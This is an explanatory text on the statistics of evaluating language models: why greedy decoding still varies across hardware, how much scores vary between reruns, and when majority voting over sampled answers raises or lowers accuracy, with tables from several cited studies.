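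Running all ten on the same questions reduces the bias somewhat, because an easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect which one comes first. If half of the error variance is shared, picking the winner adds 3.3 points instead of 4.6. The difficulty of the questions still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

The bias distorts a comparison most when only one method is tuned. A researcher who tries ten settings of a new method and compares the best with one run of the baseline should expect a gain of several points even if the method has no effect. A simple remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its score on another. Drawing fresh samples on the same questions removes the luck of sampling, but the score will still be too high if the setting happens to suit those questions.

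### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding ought to remove the luck of sampling. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. A language model adds a very large number of terms to compute each logit, so a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

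The order of the additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up the additions differently for different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to this. The lab points out that an identical batch gives identical results, which counts against the earlier common explanation that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times.

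The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When the lab used software that keeps the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

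Differently worded answers can get the same score, so Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*. They ran four open models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. BF16 is the common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

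| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The top two rows are reasoning models, whose long chains of thought contain many near-ties. In BF16, more than 90 percent of the first model's MATH-500 responses diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this account, finding that rounding barely moved token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

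The standard deviation of 9.15 points is suspiciously large. If the 30 answers varied independently, it could not exceed 9.1 points, even if the model had a 50% chance of getting each question right. An estimate from 12 runs can easily be off by a fifth, so the true figure is probably lower. But even half of it would be about as large as the roughly 5 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found between sampled runs on the same test. So for a small reasoning model in BF16, one greedy run on AIME may be little more repeatable than one sampled run.

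An evaluator who controls the hardware can make the answers repeatable by using FP32 or software that fixes the order of additions. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order software took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for a later version. A repeatable score still depends on chance, because when two tokens are nearly tied, a fixed order of additions always picks the same one, and that choice may raise or lower the score. Averaging over many responses reduces this effect: when Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, the first model's AIME accuracy in BF16 varied by only 0.4 points across six set-ups.

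### Thirty runs per configuration

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much scores change when an evaluator reruns exactly the same configuration. The revised version of the benchmark, first posted in December 2025, covers ten reasoning strategies, all using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models that answer directly. The strategies range from a plain answer to majority voting and tree searches. The six tasks have 50 to 109 questions each and include programming, science problems and sonnet writing. Most configurations have 30 runs.

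On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77 percent of head-to-head runs. In a similar comparison of models, the best one outscored its nearest rival in 88 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, a 77 percent win rate means the true gap is about as large as the standard deviation of a strategy's scores across runs. An evaluator who ran each of the two strategies once would fail to put the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time.

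Potamitis and colleagues also divided the variance of individual marks among its possible causes. The task, the question, the system and their interactions accounted for most of it, and differences between whole runs for about 1 percent. Roughly a quarter remained unexplained. This remainder, which they treat as a puzzle, is probably just the sampling term $p_i(1-p_i)$. When a system gets a question right on some runs and wrong on others, no property of the question or the system can predict which runs will be right. The small share due to whole runs is consistent with the variance formula's assumption that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next.

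For three multi-step strategies on three tasks, scores were about as spread out at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more so. These strategies call the model many times, so one different token early on can change everything that follows, and some also make random choices of their own. The result may therefore not apply to a single greedy answer.

With thirty runs, the typical 95 percent confidence interval was less than 2 points wide, compared with about 5 points for three runs. These intervals come from rerunning the same questions, so they reflect variation between runs but not the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. For a task with 100 questions and a score near 50 percent, the standard error from both sources combined can be as large as 5 points.

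Error bars also cannot reveal a systematic mistake. With the original prompts and parsers, majority voting averaged 22.8 percent across the tasks and a single chain of thought averaged 27.6 percent, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. After Potamitis and colleagues clarified the prompts and repaired the parsers, voting averaged 41.0 percent and the single chain 39.8 percent, with overlapping intervals. The original prompts and parsers had caused voting's statistically clear loss, and more reruns would only have made that loss look more certain.

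### A comparison from March 2026

Sharma (2026), in *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time*, reports that voting improved accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points over a single greedy pass on questions from Open-Platypus, a public collection of reasoning problems. Voting used six responses per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9. One language model extracted the final answers, another chose the most consistent one, and a third compared it with the answer key.

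| Experiment | Procedure | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Six sampled responses | 64.9% |
| Voting | "Self-consistency" with greedy decoding | 56.2% |
| Two-model agreement | Single response, before the check | 48.7% |
| Self-reflection | Single response, before revision | 47.2% |
| Self-reflection | After the model criticised and revised it | 50.6% |

The 56.2 percent baseline is best read as roughly the accuracy of one greedy response, which makes the gain from voting 8.7 points. Six greedy responses to one prompt should be identical, so a vote among them returns that same answer. Rounding may make some of them differ, but they would still be variations of the same reasoning.

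The 8.7-point gain over the 56.2 baseline accounts for the 9 in the claim but not the 15. The other baselines don't give 15 either, since 64.9 is 16.2 points above 48.7 and 17.7 above 47.2. But 8.7 is 15.5 percent of 56.2, so the 15 looks like a relative gain that Sharma reported as an absolute one.

One greedy response is right 56 percent of the time, but single responses in the other experiments score 8 or 9 points lower, and it is unclear why. The model, the questions or the temperature may have differed. Grading may also explain the gap, because the voting experiment graded a short extracted answer while the others graded the whole line of reasoning. Until the cause is known, scores from different experiments can't be compared directly.

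A model-based grader does not by itself create a gap in accuracy. If it accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a true accuracy of $a$ is measured as $f + (t-f)a$. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, a true gap of 10.2 points would shrink to 8.7. The grader inflates the gain only if its error rates differ between the two arms, for instance if it accepts more wrong answers from one of them.

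A more serious concern is that a language model picks the winning answer. Sharma uses it so that "2" and "two" count as the same vote, which is sensible, but a model that reads six candidate answers can also favour the one it rates as correct. It can do this only when the candidates differ, and they hardly differ in the greedy arm. Some of the 8.7 points could therefore come from the second model's judgement. Matching equivalent answers and then counting the votes with ordinary code would show whether they do. Sharma also does not report the accuracy of a single response at a temperature of 0.8, so the effect of voting cannot be separated from that of sampling.

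Sharma reports neither the number of questions nor error bars. In an unpaired comparison, an 8.7-point gap at these accuracies would need about 240 questions to be statistically significant. The gap's standard error would be 6.9 points with 100 questions and 2.2 points with 1,000. Voting plausibly improved accuracy here, but the reported results don't establish by how much.

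## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting needs no training, no second model and no answer key, so anyone who can sample from a model can use it:

1. Send the model the same prompt $m$ times at a temperature above 0, so that it writes $m$ separate chains of thought.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and discard the reasoning.
3. Count how often each answer appears, treating equivalent forms as one answer.
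4. Return the answer with the highest count.

In symbols, if the extracted answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if response $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing an answer's count by $m$ estimates $p_q(a)$, so the vote adds up the different routes to an answer, which greedy decoding does not do.

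Majority voting is strictly a plurality vote, and requiring more than half the votes would give lower scores. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) compared the two rules on 104 combinations of recent reasoning models and tests, with nine votes per question. Plurality accuracy was a median of 5.8 points higher than the share of questions where more than half the votes were correct.

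### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and tested it on four language models, one in two versions. They sampled 40 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, chose the most common answer, and averaged accuracy over ten runs. The baseline was one greedy response to the same prompt. In the table, MultiArith contains simple arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

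| Model | GSM8K, greedy → vote | MultiArith, greedy → vote | StrategyQA, greedy → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 15.0 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 59.5 → 82.7 | 56.7 → 61.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 |

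Voting did not lower the score on any of the 12 arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tests, but some gains were close to zero. UL2 could not join the last letters of four words with either greedy decoding or voting. On a coin-flip puzzle with two possible answers, voting raised its accuracy from 50.4 to 50.5 percent. Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten samples.

These gains combine the effect of voting with that of switching from greedy decoding to sampling. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, UL2 scored 23.6 percent with greedy decoding, 19.7 with one sample, 24.9 with a vote over five samples and 25.3 with a vote over ten. Sampling alone lowered accuracy and voting more than made up for the loss, but these small differences are uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points.

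The samples also have to differ enough from one another. Wang and colleagues collected 40 votes from LaMDA by reordering the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and decoding greedily each time. This method scored 19.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 27.7 percent for 40 answers sampled from one prompt.

Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigns to its chain of thought can lower accuracy. For PaLM on GSM8K, weighting by raw probability gave 59.9 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for a plain count. A chain's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short chains dominate the weighted vote. Probable chains also appear more often in the sample, so weighting counts their probability twice. Correcting for length gave 74.1 percent, about the same as the plain count, because the corrected probabilities were nearly equal. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026)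 describes the plain count as still the default and notes modest gains from ranked voting methods.

### Ties, missing answers and notation

Evaluators break ties in different ways. Gui and colleagues choose at random among the tied answers. Mehta (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026) takes the tied answer that came first, which is equivalent to choosing at random when the samples are independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) take the lowest-numbered answer, which can favour small numbers on AIME. In their GPT-4.1 data, with 50 votes per question, the top answers tied in 7.5 percent of votes on AIME and 0.8 percent on GPQA Diamond.

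Voting between two responses does not improve accuracy, because they either agree or tie, and a random choice between them is right exactly as often as a single response. When Wang and colleagues combined one greedy answer from PaLM with one from LaMDA, accuracy on GSM8K was 36.9 percent, which is almost exactly the average of the two models' separate scores, as expected.

Some responses contain no usable answer. The evaluator can exclude these invalid responses from the vote or count them all as votes for the same wrong answer. Gui and colleagues found that this choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and on SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, because few responses were invalid. The choice mattered far more in an older collection, where 23 percent of responses were invalid. On one test with two options, Vicuna-13B scored 68 percent when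 invalid responses were excluded and 19 percent when they were counted.

Different notation can split the votes for a correct answer. On one algebra question in Gui and colleagues' data, nine responses gave 5.5 and four gave 11/2, and their parser counted these as different answers. Voting has to group equivalent answers without the answer key, but even using the key to merge all the correct forms would have raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's voted accuracy on MATH-500 by only 0.8 points. The extraction method had a much larger effect. Keeping only the last boxed expression, exactly as written, left 36.5 percent of responses without a usable answer and lowered voted accuracy from 54.9 to 37.4 percent.

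Vote counts are uninformative for free-form tasks because two correct proofs or essays almost never match word for word, so every response gets one vote. Wang and colleagues limit the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, and suggest extending it if there is a way to measure whether two open-ended responses agree. A language model can make that comparison, as in Sharma's experiment, but its own judgement of the answers may then influence the result.

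### When there are two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$. With an odd number of votes $m$, the vote is right if more than half the samples are:

$$P_m(p) = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j} p^j (1-p)^{m-j}$$

With five votes and $p = 0.6$, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. They add up to 0.68, so voting improves on a single sample. With $p = 0.4$, the sum is 0.32, and voting makes the result worse. With 25 votes, the two sums become 0.85 and 0.15.

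As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is correct tends to 1 if $p$ is above one half. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives two proofs of it. If $p$ is below one half, the probability tends to 0, and at exactly one half voting has no effect.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses a formula for what each extra pair of votes adds. Two new votes can change the outcome only if the existing count is one vote apart and both go to the side that is behind. Going from $2n+1$ votes to $2n+3$ therefore changes the probability of a correct result by

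$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{n+1}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so for a single question, adding votes either always raises the probability of a correct majority or always lowers it. Each added pair of votes changes the probability less than the pair before. At $p = 0.6$, going from one vote to three adds 0.048, the next pair adds 0.035 and the next 0.028. The probability changes quickly when $p$ is far from one half and slowly when it is close. At $p = 0.51$, even 25 votes raise the probability only to 0.54.

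### When there are many

With more than two possible answers, the outcome also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and every wrong sample gives the same answer, a vote over three samples is right with probability 0.35, and this probability approaches 0 as more samples are added. If the wrong samples instead split evenly between two answers, the probability is 0.42 and approaches 1.

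In a starker example from Gui and colleagues, eight of 20 stored responses to a question are correct, and an evaluator takes a vote over nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer and 97.8 percent if they all give different answers.

An evaluator who records only whether each sampled answer was right or wrong cannot reconstruct the accuracy of majority voting. For four configurations of recent open models on SuperGPQA, these records left the nine-vote accuracy uncertain by 16 to 33 points. Also recording the number of invalid responses and the number of answer options reduced the uncertainty to between 8 and 14 points. An evaluator who counts how often each answer occurs can compute the accuracy exactly by averaging over all possible sets of nine responses. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks publish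 these counts.

The number of votes needed depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with $m$ votes and $A$ possible answers, the most likely answer wins with probability at least

$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$$

Question 1 in the two-question benchmark from the first section has four possible answers and a margin of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the bound guarantees 95 percent reliability with 364 votes. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 85 votes. With either method, halving the margin roughly quadruples the votes required.

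As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of majority voting levels off while pass@k keeps rising, a pattern that *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) analyses. Once the most likely answer has a secure lead, more samples do not change the result of the vote, but they can still produce a rare correct answer for the first time, which raises pass@k.

### The accuracy of a whole benchmark

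Bay and Yearick's result gives the limit of voted accuracy: the share of questions whose correct answer is the most probable one, or mode. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove the same limit, which for $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(y_i = \arg\max_a p_i(a)\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$ and $p_i(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This assumes that no question has an exact tie for first place.

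The change in score from unlimited voting is this limit minus single-sample accuracy. If the correct answer has probability $p$, the question's score rises by $1-p$ when that answer is the mode and falls by $p$ when another answer is. In the two-question benchmark, question 1 gains 0.60 and question 2 loses 0.30, so the average score rises 15 points, from 35 to 50 percent.

Majority voting doesn't change accuracy on questions that a model always or never gets right. It raises accuracy most on questions where the correct answer is only slightly more common than each of many different wrong answers, and lowers it most where the correct answer is a close second. Voting can therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, even when both have the same single-sample accuracy.

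Liu illustrates this with five mixes of two-answer questions. Each mix has a single-sample accuracy of 75 percent, and the formula for two answers gives its accuracy at 5 and 25 votes.

| Mix of questions, by chance of a correct sample | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% at 1, 25% at 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 67% at 1, 33% at 0.25 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
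| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| 58% at 1, 21% at 0.6, 21% at 0.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| 49% at 1, 51% at 0.51 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 100.0 |

In the third row, accuracy rises and then falls. Accuracy on the questions at 0.9 reaches 0.99 with only five votes and can barely improve after that, while accuracy on the questions at 0.4 declines more slowly but keeps declining. An evaluator would report a 4-point gain from comparing one vote with five, but a 4-point loss from comparing one vote with 101. In the fourth row, accuracy falls and then rises, because the questions at 0.2 lose accuracy quickly and those at 0.6 gain it slowly.

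The last row shows why extrapolating is risky. Its accuracy has a limit of 100 percent, but 25 votes add only 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues prove that accuracy converges exponentially to its limit on any fixed set of questions, but convergence can be extremely slow if the top answers to some questions are nearly tied.

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to assign one of four labels to each of 500 factual claims. As they increased the number of responses per claim from 2 to 1,000, the accuracy of the majority vote first rose and then fell. On one claim the model chose the correct label 67 percent of the time, so voting helped. On another it chose the correct label 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong label 56 percent, so voting hurt. When they separated the claims into these two kinds, accuracy rose steadily with more responses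 on the first kind and fell steadily on the second.

Voting has also lowered accuracy in more recent models, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the most likely answer is wrong. In multi-step agent tasks, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found gains of at most 2 points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer in every run. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the majority answer was correct in 78.4 percent of cases, but at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7 percent, so a better selection method could improve accuracy.

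### What independence requires

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters. For a given question, samples from one model are independent as long as the software draws each one separately from the same distribution. Training can pull all the samples towards the same wrong answer without making them dependent, because that pull is part of the distribution, $p_q$, which the formulas already take into account.

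Samples are not independent when the question is unknown. In the third mix in the table, a random sample is right 75 percent of the time, but a second sample is right 82 percent of the time if the first one was, since a correct first answer suggests an easy question. This is why the binomial formula gives the wrong result when applied to a benchmark's average accuracy. For $p = 0.75$ and five votes it predicts 90 percent, while none of the five mixes gets above 79. A correct calculation applies the formula to each question separately and averages the results.

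Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's sampled answers behave like independent votes. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They compared the simulation with other runs in which a wrong answer won the vote, and measured how much of the agreement on that answer it reproduced. For five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME.

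The shortfall for GPT-4.1 might mean that samples within a run were similar for some reason other than sharing a question. But the GPT-4.1 data came from another group's public collection, which did not record the temperature. Zhang and colleagues sampled the open models themselves under one fixed protocol. Allowing GPT-4.1's preferences among answers to vary from run to run was more than enough to explain the gap. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the shortfall comes from GPT-4.1 itself or from how its answers were collected.

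An evaluator can also accidentally make the sampled answers depend on each other. Reusing a random seed or a cached response produces copies, and 20 copies of one response provide no more information than one. Asking for several solutions in a single response lets the model use its earlier answers when writing the next. Debate between models deliberately shares earlier answers in a similar way.

Majority voting can also combine answers from different prompts or models. When Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples from PaLM, each prompted with a different set of worked examples, GSM8K accuracy was 75.4 percent, one point higher than with a single set. The vote converges to the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts or models, so weak models can outvote a strong one. A vote among single greedy answers from PaLM, LaMDA and the older GPT-3 scored 33.3 percent on GSM8K, compared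 with 56.5 percent for PaLM alone.

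## When voting adds little or lowers accuracy

When Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting in 2022, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points. Studies of stronger models from 2025 and 2026 mostly found gains of a point or two, and sometimes losses. One explanation is that these models repeat the same mistake in every sample, so voting cannot correct it. Another is that they make so few mistakes on these tests that no procedure could raise accuracy much.

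### Five answers to each LSAT question

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the chains of thought of its much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 1,037 questions from ten past exams, five times each. The table compares the first of the five answers with the majority vote and includes the score from a separate run with one answer per question.

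| Model | Separate run | First of five | Vote of five | Questions gained | Questions lost | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 18 | 0 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 13 | 4 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 14 | 3 | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 9 | 2 | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 14 | 2 | 92.8% |
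| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 11 | 7 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 98 | 58 | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 99 | 48 | 44.6% |

The six larger models gained less than 2 points each. Four of these gains were statistically significant, but Ku considers all six too small to matter in practice. On a newer 77-question exam, released after the models' training data ended, each larger model's votes were unanimous on 92 to 97 percent of questions. Voting raised each of these models' scores by at most two questions.

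Voting raised the two small models' accuracy by 3.9 and 4.9 points, but it also got dozens of questions wrong that their first answers had got right. Voting may still have been the better choice for those questions. If each sample is right with probability 0.6 and all the wrong samples agree, a vote of five turns a wrong first answer into a right one 19 percent of the time and a right one into a wrong one 11 percent of the time, so voting is still more likely to give the right answer.

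Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are deterministic, meaning that they usually give the same wrong answer all five times. The counts only partly support this. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them, so most of those errors did not recur in most of the samples. But accuracy on the first answers also looks unusually low. In three separate runs with different prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent on the same questions, and compared with those scores, voting would gain at most 0.4 points. The average accuracy across all five answers would have been a more stable baseline.

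### Gains as a share of the errors

A model that scores 97 percent can't gain 4 points. To compare models with different amounts of headroom, divide the gain by the headroom:

$$g = \frac{A_{\text{vote}} - A_1}{1 - A_1}$$

where $A_1$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $A_{\text{vote}}$ is the accuracy of the vote. The result is the net share of errors that voting removes. For the LSAT, with the first answer as the baseline, it is 64 percent for GPT-5, between 23 and 44 percent for the next four models, 7 percent for QwQ-32B, and 9 and 14 percent for the two small models. By this measure voting did more for most of the larger models than for the small ones, although the small ones had larger gains in points.

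The share of errors removed is an unreliable measure when few errors remain. With the separate run as the baseline, GPT-5 goes from about 12 errors to 10, and the share removed falls from 64 percent to about 17 percent.

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues against routine voting after varying the number of samples from two Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, 20 samples raised the smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy by 0.4 points but used roughly 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at about 10 samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98 percent to 99.2 percent with three samples and 99.6 percent with 15.

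Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so its 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA is a single question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are also consistent with a set of 250, on which voting would have cut its errors from five to one. That is an 80 percent reduction, but even if voting made no correct answers wrong, the two methods would differ on only four questions. If they were equally accurate, there would be a 12.5 percent chance of all four favoring the same method.

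Loo attributes Flash-Lite's decline to extra samples that add occasional wrong answers to problems the model already solves. That explanation does not hold for a plain majority vote, because extra samples only help on questions the model usually gets right. In these experiments, though, a second model read the chains of thought and picked the most consistent answer, and it may have made more mistakes as the number of chains grew. The decline could also come from chance, or from questions where the most common answer is wrong. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be too easy to show where voting still helps.

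### The same weights with reasoning on and off

All eight LSAT models reason before answering, yet the small ones rarely gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning on a vote, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. The study also included two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, there were eight configurations. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, producing 74,944 samples.

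The main measurement is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question's samples are identical. If a question has $n$ wrong samples and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight samples are right and six are wrong. If four of the wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and 12 wins the vote by four to two. If all six wrong answers differ, the index is 0 and the right answer wins with two votes. If all six are the same, the index is 1.

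Althoubi averaged the index over every question with at least two wrong samples. AMC here is a set of 83 contest questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | Qwen3-32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

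In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If the switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. The comparisons are not fully independent, and four of the ten differences have confidence intervals that include zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten differences have the same direction. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers matched often even with reasoning off. GPQA Diamond has three wrong options per question, and wrong answers spread evenly over them would match only a third of the time.

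Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the two modes get different questions wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers on 25 questions with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. The index could be higher with reasoning on only because the questions the model still gets wrong are harder. To check this, Althoubi kept only the questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such questions, and in the other nine the index was still higher with reasoning on. The typical difference barely changed, from 0.133 to 0.124.

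Althoubi also found that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the three mathematics tests to 43 to 65 percent of the number without it. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a model that is right more often gives fewer wrong answers, which can by itself reduce the number of distinct answers.

Reasoning may have this effect because it removes careless slips, which produce many different wrong answers, but leaves misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer each time. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of whatever Qwen's training taught the models to do in each mode.

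Voting should help less when wrong answers coincide more often, and the MATH-500 results appear to fit this. Eight votes added an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning configurations and 3.5 points for the four others. But the reasoning configurations had only about a third as much room to improve.

| Configuration on MATH-500 | First answer | Vote of eight | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
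| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8 | 96.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4 | 89.4 | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8 | 97.0 | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4 | 89.8 | 30% |
| Average of all four reasoning configurations | 95.7 | 96.8 | 25% |
| Average of all four others | 86.3 | 89.8 | 25% |

The threefold difference disappears when the gain is measured as the share of errors that voting removes. An earlier version of the paper presented the difference as a finding, which Althoubi withdrew. The baseline is again the first answer, but the conclusion also holds with the average accuracy of all eight samples, where voting removes 21 percent of errors for the reasoning configurations and 23 percent for the others. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16 percent of errors for the reasoning configurations and 9 percent for the others.

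Voting works as well with reasoning on as with it off, even though the wrong answers agree more. Althoubi attributes this to a drop in the number of questions on which at most three of the eight samples are right, where the outcome can depend on how the wrong answers are spread. These questions made up 36.9 percent of the total on average with reasoning off, but only 13.6 percent with it on.

On questions where one to three of the eight samples were right, voting gave the right answer 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning configurations and 14.4 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A single sample on these questions is right between 12.5 and 37.5 percent of the time, so voting lowered the reasoning configurations' accuracy on them. The overall gain came from questions with more right samples, where the right answer usually or always wins the vote.

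### How most questions can get worse while the average rises

On a hard enough test, voting can lower accuracy on more questions than it improves. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests this on GPQA Diamond with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that do not reason at length. Each model answered all 198 questions at least 64 times, and the paper compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each question.

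Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy nevertheless rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent. A made-up test of ten questions shows how both can be true:

| Questions | Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a large vote is right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six on which a wrong answer is most common | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
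| Four on which the right answer is most common | 0.70 | 1 | +0.30 |
| All ten | 0.37 | 0.40 | +0.03 |

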